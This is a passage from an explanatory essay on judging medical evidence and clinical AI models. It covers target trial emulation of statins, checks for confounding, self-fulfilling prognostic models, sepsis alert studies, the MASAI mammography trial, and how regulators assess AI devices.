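Prasad's own example is weaker. He describes an emulation on statins and dementia that a 9,000-person randomized trial "completely contradicts" a few days later. The timing fits a Danish study and the Australian trial STAREE, which Reshef reported together (*Should adults over 70 take statins?*, 2026). The Danish researchers followed over 132,000 people with type 2 diabetes, and those who started statins within a year of their diagnosis were 15% less likely to develop dementia than those who never took them (Santos Paulo, *An everyday pill could cut dementia risk in diabetics, study suggests*, 2026). But STAREE enrolled people over 70 without diabetes (Demasi, *What do statins really offer the over 70s?*, 2026). If Prasad means these studies, their results could differ because they studied different patients. Emulations can also disagree with one another. PsyPost's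 *Common cholesterol medications do not alter long term dementia risk* describes one that found no long-term effect.

*In Praise of Observational Evidence* (Finke, 2026) argues that observational evidence is the better choice more often than people think, partly because it is cheap and plentiful. In the 18th century, Laplace used nearly two million birth records to show that the share of boys differed slightly between London and Paris. A trial would need more than 400,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 percentage points in an outcome that occurs about half the time. However, large numbers reduce only chance error, and Laplace was describing two cities rather than estimating a treatment's effect.

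The case for emulation is stronger for patients whom trials leave out. Researchers can first emulate an existing trial, or study a group for whom the answer is known, and then apply the same design to those patients. In *Cardiovascular outcomes and safety associated with statin therapy for primary prevention*, Wan and colleagues checked their method on diabetic patients in Hong Kong aged 60–74, for whom there is more trial evidence, and then estimated the effect of statins in older diabetic patients. At ages 75–84, starting a statin was associated with a hazard ratio of 0.69 for cardiovascular disease and 0.65 for death from any cause.

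The second figure is suspicious because people of that age also die of cancer, infections and other illnesses that statins are not known to prevent, so one would expect the drug to reduce deaths overall by less than it reduces heart disease. Doctors may have been less likely to start a statin in frail patients with little time to live. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure lifestyle or the reasons for prescribing, and they call for trials.

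A drug like a statin can be tested in a randomized trial. When a trial isn't possible, doctors still have to decide whether to treat, and if they don't use patient records to emulate a trial, they often rely on a less careful reading of the same clinical experience. How far to rely on an emulation depends on how well the records capture the reasons for treatment and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

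### Checks and reporting

Tjandra and colleagues recommend treating results from causal machine learning as hypotheses rather than findings, with the most promising ones going on to randomized trials. Leo Anthony Celi, one of the group, also worked on the AI Clinician. They want researchers to draw the causal graph first, consult the doctors who made the treatment decisions, and run sensitivity analyses for hidden confounding. They also propose four checks:

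- **Global null analysis:** invent a treatment that has no effect and see whether the method finds one.
- **Negative control:** analyse a real treatment that experts know has no effect on the outcome.
- **Plasmode simulation:** keep the real patients' characteristics, simulate outcomes with a known effect and see whether the method recovers it.
- **Comparison of methods:** see whether different models agree on the direction and size of the effect.

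In the heart-failure study, the negative control, digoxin, exposed a missing confounder that other checks did not. Every method passed Fan and colleagues' simulation, which was much like a plasmode simulation, when the confounders were available. The methods also agreed that digoxin raises the death rate, because all of them lacked the same confounder. A made-up treatment assigned at random would probably have revealed nothing either, since no doctor would have chosen it for the sicker patients.

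A negative control can also be an outcome. If people who start statins die less often in road accidents, the difference reflects who takes statins rather than what the drug does. Either kind of control is useful only if it shares the suspected confounding. A control drug that doctors prescribe for unrelated reasons could show no association with the outcome even if the treatment of interest were badly confounded.

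*Transparent reporting of observational studies emulating a Target Trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, 2025) presents the TARGET statement, a 21-item reporting checklist for emulations in general. The team developed it with an expert panel and tested it on 108 potential users. Under the checklist, researchers should label the study as an emulation, specify the target trial and the assumptions needed to identify its effect, explain how they mapped each part of the protocol onto the data, and report how sensitive the estimate is to those choices. Only 16 of the 49 studies in the BMJ review had followed any reporting guideline.

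In that review, neither following a reporting guideline nor registering a protocol was associated with closer agreement with randomized trials. Fan and colleagues specified their protocol according to TARGET and still got the wrong answer for both drugs. They did report that the grade of heart failure was missing for nearly all patients, which gave careful readers a reason to doubt the estimates.

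## What happens when predictions guide treatment

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, the model needs the same kind of evidence as a drug. We can add O, the output of a model that reads the scan, to the six-variable graph from the first section. While a hospital is only testing the model, O has an arrow from the scan and no outgoing arrows. When doctors start to see the output, the graph gains an arrow from O to treatment, and the equation for treatment becomes T = f(A, D, L, O, U). Installing the model is therefore an intervention on how doctors choose treatments.

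Accuracy tests use data from the old treatment equation. The effect of deployment depends on something else:

change in average survival = share of patients whose treatment changes × average effect of the change on them

The share can stay at zero even when the model is accurate, because doctors ignore it or would have made the same choice anyway. The effect can also be negative, as it would have been if doctors had followed the asthma rule and sent asthmatics home.

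### Self-fulfilling predictions

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves treatment for the patients it expects to live longest. Fast-growing tumours shorten life, but they also respond better to radiation. The hospital therefore stops treating exactly the patients who benefit.

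Here is an invented version with 100 patients in each group:

| | Survivors when everyone was treated | Survivors when the model guides treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours | 70 | 70 (still treated) |
| Fast tumours | 50 | 30 (no longer treated) |
| All 200 | 120 (60%) | 100 (50%) |

The AUC is the fraction of all pairs of one survivor and one patient who died that the model ranks correctly, with ties counted as half. Before deployment, 120 patients survived and 80 died, which makes 9,600 pairs. The model ranks 3,500 of them correctly (70 × 50) and ties on 4,600, so its AUC is 5,800 / 9,600 = 0.60. After deployment there are 10,000 pairs, with 4,900 ranked correctly and 4,200 ties, so the AUC rises to 0.70 even though 20 more patients died.

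van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients fares worse than before. They prove that a model can be both. The proof covers a simple setting, in which one yes-or-no feature divides the patients, the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and the new rule treats only one of the two groups. The mix of patients also has to stay the same. In a simulation of this setting, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared with ordinary treatment effects, and some gained more than 0.1 in AUC.

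The change in AUC can still be informative to someone who knows the old policy and the new rule:

| The model directs treatment to | Policy before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor prognosis | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
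| Patients with a poor prognosis | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |

Most alert systems resemble the third row, where effective treatment makes a model look worse. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients die without treatment, and that treating the high-risk group cuts its deaths to 15. Total deaths fall by half, from 50 to 25, but the AUC also drops, from 0.70 to 0.56, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC might switch the model off.

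The table rarely matches what happens in real hospitals, because doctors were already treating some patients in each group and other things change at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave varied treatment policies and features with more than two values for later work.

### Why lasting calibration can be a bad sign

A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 70% chance of survival, 70% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if deploying it made no difference to the outcome it predicts, because for each group, either the treatment did not change or changing it had no effect.

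Before deployment, the radiotherapy model's predicted survival rates of 70% and 50% were calibrated. It still predicts 50% for patients with fast tumours, but only 30% of them now survive. A calibration check would reveal this error, whereas the rise in AUC looked like an improvement. The usual response would be to retrain the model on recent patients. The new version would predict 30%, and because the hospital would go on withholding treatment, the model would be calibrated even though the treatment policy was bad.

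A result from decision-curve analysis, a common way to judge prediction models, seems to suggest the opposite. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) explains why acting on a calibrated model is expected to do no harm overall, compared with treating everyone or no one, though it can harm subgroups. Harm here means a loss of "net benefit", which is the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives. If the hospital treats patients with at least a 60% chance of survival, each treated patient who dies subtracts 1.5 times as much as each treated survivor adds.

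On the old radiotherapy data, treating only slow tumours has a net benefit of (70 − 1.5 × 30) / 200 = 0.125, while treating everyone has a net benefit of (120 − 1.5 × 80) / 200 = 0. The policy that leads to 20 more deaths therefore has the higher net benefit, because the calculation counts every treated patient who survives as a benefit, whether or not treatment saved them. The two results are compatible, since net benefit is calculated with the outcomes in the data held fixed.

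### Sepsis alerts without randomization

A sepsis model can be accurate on past records without being useful to doctors. The Epic Sepsis Model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, this fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before they ordered a blood culture. Much of what the model detected was the doctors' own suspicion. In an outside test on 38,455 hospitalizations, summarized in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a widely used commercial sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Van Amsterdam and colleagues caution that such a low AUC could partly reflect alerts that worked. Even so, an alert is of little use when doctors already suspect sepsis.

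TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins, has better evidence. Researchers followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). The researchers did not randomize how clinicians responded, although *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial. Sepsis with unusual symptoms may be both harder to recognize and more likely to kill, which would make fast confirmation look more useful than it is. The study also compared quick with slow responses to an alert, so even without confounding it would measure the benefit of responding quickly rather than the benefit of installing TREWS.

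*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared patients before and after two emergency departments in San Diego installed COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis and alerts nurses. It covered 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before installation and 1,152 in the 145 days after.

| | Deaths in hospital |
|---|---|
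| Before the alert | 10.3% |
| After the alert | 9.5% |
| Forecast for the later period without the alert | 11.4% (9.8% to 13.0%) |

The reported benefit of 1.9 percentage points is the gap between the forecast death rate and the actual one. More than half of that gap comes from the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The actual drop was 0.8 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The forecast may well be the better comparison, because it adjusts for trends, seasons and how ill the patients were, but the result depends on it. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

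The definition of sepsis could also distort the comparison. Researchers usually find sepsis patients in records partly through orders for cultures and antibiotics. Because an alert prompts such orders, it could add milder cases to the count and lower the death rate without saving anyone. The published totals work out at 7.2 sepsis patients a day before COMPOSER and 7.9 after, with about 0.75 deaths a day in both periods. But winter infections may instead explain the increase, since the later period ran from December to April, and the patients' recorded severity barely changed. COMPOSER may still have helped, but these figures don't show that fewer people died each day.

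Some evidence does suggest that the alert worked as intended. Nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately after more than half of the alerts, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. The full recommended set of early treatments went to 53.4% of patients, compared with a forecast of 48.4%. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group from the same months and did not study patients without sepsis who may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

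### Randomized trials of alerts

Randomly choosing who gets the alert removes the confounding, but what a trial can show depends on which outcome the researchers measure. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, of which only three looked at clinical results. One was a cluster-randomized trial, which randomized groups rather than individual patients, at a single centre in Thailand. About 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is evidence that the alert sped up treatment. But antibiotic timing is a mediator between the alert and survival, and whether faster treatment saves lives depends on how much these patients benefited from getting antibiotics sooner.

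An alert can be correct and still not help. In a trial published in *The BMJ* in 2021, F. Perry Wilson and colleagues randomized 6,030 hospital patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and sent an electronic alert to the doctors of half of them. The alert applied a simple rule to a standard blood test, without machine learning, so there was little doubt that the patients met the definition. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% in the other group.

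At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the other patients. Nobody has a convincing explanation, and the difference may be chance because it comes from a small part of the trial, but it is a reason not to assume that extra information is harmless. The trial also randomized individual patients, so doctors who saw alerts for some may have become more attentive to the rest, which would have hidden part of any effect.

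### The MASAI mammography trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, is among the largest randomized tests of medical AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists.

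The main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer found between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed clear. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that the trial randomized 105,934 women and found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI was not worse by more than a set margin.

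The AusDoc headline *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* overstates the evidence. The 12% reduction corresponds to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time.

The evidence that AI found more cancers at screening is stronger. In an earlier analysis, described in ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), screening with AI detected 29% more cancers, and in another it reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. The medical reference service epocrates gives a sensitivity of 73.8% without AI and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. Together these figures imply a sensitivity of about 80% with AI.

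Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found. By the same arithmetic, screening found roughly 76 more cancers with AI, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the additional cancers would have been found in later rounds, and finding them earlier may save lives. Others might never have caused illness, and finding those leads to unnecessary treatment. Data on deaths from breast cancer would help show whether the benefit outweighs the harm, but they take many years to collect.

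Because the trial was randomized, its results can be attributed to the AI-supported workflow as a whole. According to Lund University, the software determined how many radiologists read each scan and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial cannot separate the effects of these two functions, so a clinic that adopted only one could get a different result.

### Treating AI as an intervention

Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that developers should start from the patient outcome they hope to improve and work backwards to the model. One of their examples is a model that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram. Its training labels exist only for patients who also had a heart ultrasound. If the hospital runs the model only on patients already due for an ultrasound, it may avoid some unnecessary scans, but it cannot find people whose disease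 nobody suspects. Running the model on everyone who has an electrocardiogram could find them, but the disease is rarer in that population, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

One of two cheaper tests that Joshi and colleagues recommend before a randomized trial is a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but doctors don't see its output. One such trial found that a model for blocked kidneys in infants did worse than expected, partly because the infants' ages and the image format differed from the training data. Since doctors don't see the output, the causal graph of a silent trial has no arrow from output to treatment. The trial can therefore reveal that a model predicts poorly, but not whether using an accurate model helps patients.

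The other test, off-policy evaluation, uses records to estimate how patients would have fared under the model's advice. It requires that the records contain the confounders and that doctors sometimes did what the model would recommend. Critics of the AI Clinician doubted that either condition was met. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* suggests target trial emulation when a real trial isn't possible, and recommends that researchers specify both the model and the action that follows an alert. Off-policy evaluation and target trial emulation are both vulnerable to hidden confounding, as are drug-effect estimates from records.

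van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomized trial the best test, with some caregivers randomly chosen to have access to the model. Randomizing caregivers avoids the problem in the kidney trial, where the same doctor might treat patients with and without alerts. It doesn't require the records to contain every confounder, but it needs enough caregivers or hospitals for the groups to be comparable.

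### One trial for several versions

A drug stays the same after its trial, whereas developers keep updating their models. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, work out what a finished trial implies about a model that was not in it. In their graph, a model affects patients in two ways: through its output for each patient, and through its overall performance, which influences how far doctors trust it. They make four main assumptions:

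- **Randomization and completeness:** the trial assigned models at random, and output and performance account for a model's whole effect.
- **Performance:** with the same output for the same patient, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome.
- **Neutral output:** when a model raises no alert, its performance makes no difference, so data from hospitals without a model can be used too.
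- **Limits:** the outcome has a known minimum and maximum, such as death and survival.

In an invented trial, a model alerted doctors to 200 of every 1,000 patients, and 160 of those 200 survived. An updated model with the same performance would alert doctors to the same 200 patients and another 100, of whom 89 survived in the trial without an alert. Of the remaining 700, 686 survived. The trial results predict 846 survivors among the 900 patients for whom the two models agree. The trial did not test how the other 100 would fare with an alert, so total survival under the new model could be anywhere from 846 to 946, compared with 935 under the old one. Chen and Oberst prove that such bounds cannot be narrowed without further assumptions.

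They therefore advise testing several different models in the same trial, so that more kinds of patient receive each output. This also lets researchers check the assumptions. If patients who got the same output did worse under the better-performing model, the performance assumption is false, though passing the test does not prove it true.

Greater accuracy alone is a poor reason to adopt a model update. In Chen and Oberst's simulation, doctors already watch the patients most likely to fall ill, so alerts about them help little. The published settings imply that 48% of patients survive with a new model that is 62.5% accurate, while 71% survive with another that is only 47.5% accurate but flags the patients whom an alert helps most.

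In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, later called the performance assumption "likely invalid outside a narrow range of settings", because doctors who trust a model also follow its mistakes. They instead assume that trust helps when a prediction is correct and hurts when it is wrong, and that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one.

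Suppose 40 of the 100 newly flagged patients have the disease. Suppose also that 30 of those 40 survived in the trial, as did 59 of the 60 without the disease. With alerts, at least 30 of the 40 should then survive, and at most 59 of the 60. The range for survivors among all 1,000 patients narrows to 876–945, which is still wide, mainly because nothing limits the harm that false alerts could do.

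In five simulations based on bail decisions, the new bounds were 0.12 to 0.45 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 to 0.80 for the older method. All of them contained the true value. The method has not yet proved useful on clinical data, and its assumptions suit diagnosis better than prognosis. It needs the true label for every patient, and the prediction must not affect that label. A sepsis alert could break this condition by prompting treatment that prevents the sepsis. In the radiotherapy example, even a correct prediction of death did harm, because the hospital responded by withholding treatment.

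### The value of a test result

A diagnostic device usually helps patients only by changing their treatment. *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, from August 2026, therefore separates two quantities. Explanatory effectiveness measures how much a test result reveals about who benefits from a treatment. Pragmatic effectiveness measures how much the result improves outcomes when doctors use it:

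value of the test = average outcome under the best treatment rule with the result − average outcome under the best rule without it

Only patients whose treatment differs between the two rules contribute to this value. Suppose that half the patients have fast tumours, and radiotherapy raises their six-month survival from 30% to 50%. The other half have slow tumours, and 70% of them survive with or without radiotherapy. A test of tumour growth would then identify the group that benefits. Without the test, the best rule is to treat everyone, and 60% survive. If doctors use the test to treat only patients with fast tumours, survival is still 60%. The test does not improve survival, but it spares half the patients the side effects, so an analysis that counted side effects would give it a positive value. The harm in the earlier example came from the hospital's rule, which used the same information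 badly.

Like back-door adjustment, estimating the value from data requires exchangeability and overlap among patients with the same background and test result. The definition also assumes that doctors use what they know as well as possible. To evaluate actual practice, researchers can replace the best decision rules with the ones doctors follow. This shows whether a device improves doctors' information, their decisions or both.

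The paper illustrates the method with synthetic data on 603 patients, modelled on a trial in colorectal cancer. The test detects mutations in KRAS, a gene that affects whether a certain drug works. Testing changed the recommended treatment for 52% of patients and added an estimated 12.6 days of life (−8.1 to 33.3). When doctors could already use age, region and general fitness to choose treatment, testing changed the recommendation for 21% and added an estimated 8.2 days (−4.6 to 21.1). Both intervals include zero, even though KRAS status explained much of the variation in treatment effect. Because the data are synthetic, these results are not evidence about KRAS testing.

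### What regulators ask for

Regulators mostly ask whether a device performs as intended, which is a lower standard than showing that it improves patients' outcomes. Chen and Oberst note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved more than 1,000 devices that use AI. Most reached the market after the maker showed that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which does not generally require a trial of patient outcomes.

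The FDA's principles of good machine learning practice call for data that represent the intended patients, testing under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring of performance after deployment. Joshi and colleagues argue that monitoring should also cover the effect on patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues made the same criticism of the FDA's principles and of a European Medicines Agency paper. Both documents centred on predictive performance, and the radiotherapy model would pass if AUC were the only measure.

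Updating a model raises the problem again. In 2025 the FDA issued guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a maker describes changes to a model in advance and can then make them without a new application each time. *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices* proposes classifying such changes by whether they alter the information doctors receive, the rule for choosing treatment based on it, or both. A change to the rule can harm patients even if the predictions stay the same.

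The FDA requires a closer link to treatment for companion diagnostics, which are tests essential to using a particular drug safely and effectively. The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires evidence of clinical benefit, but the benefit can be an outcome related to diagnosis or an improvement in how doctors manage patients. A manufacturer can therefore meet this requirement without showing that patients live longer or feel better.
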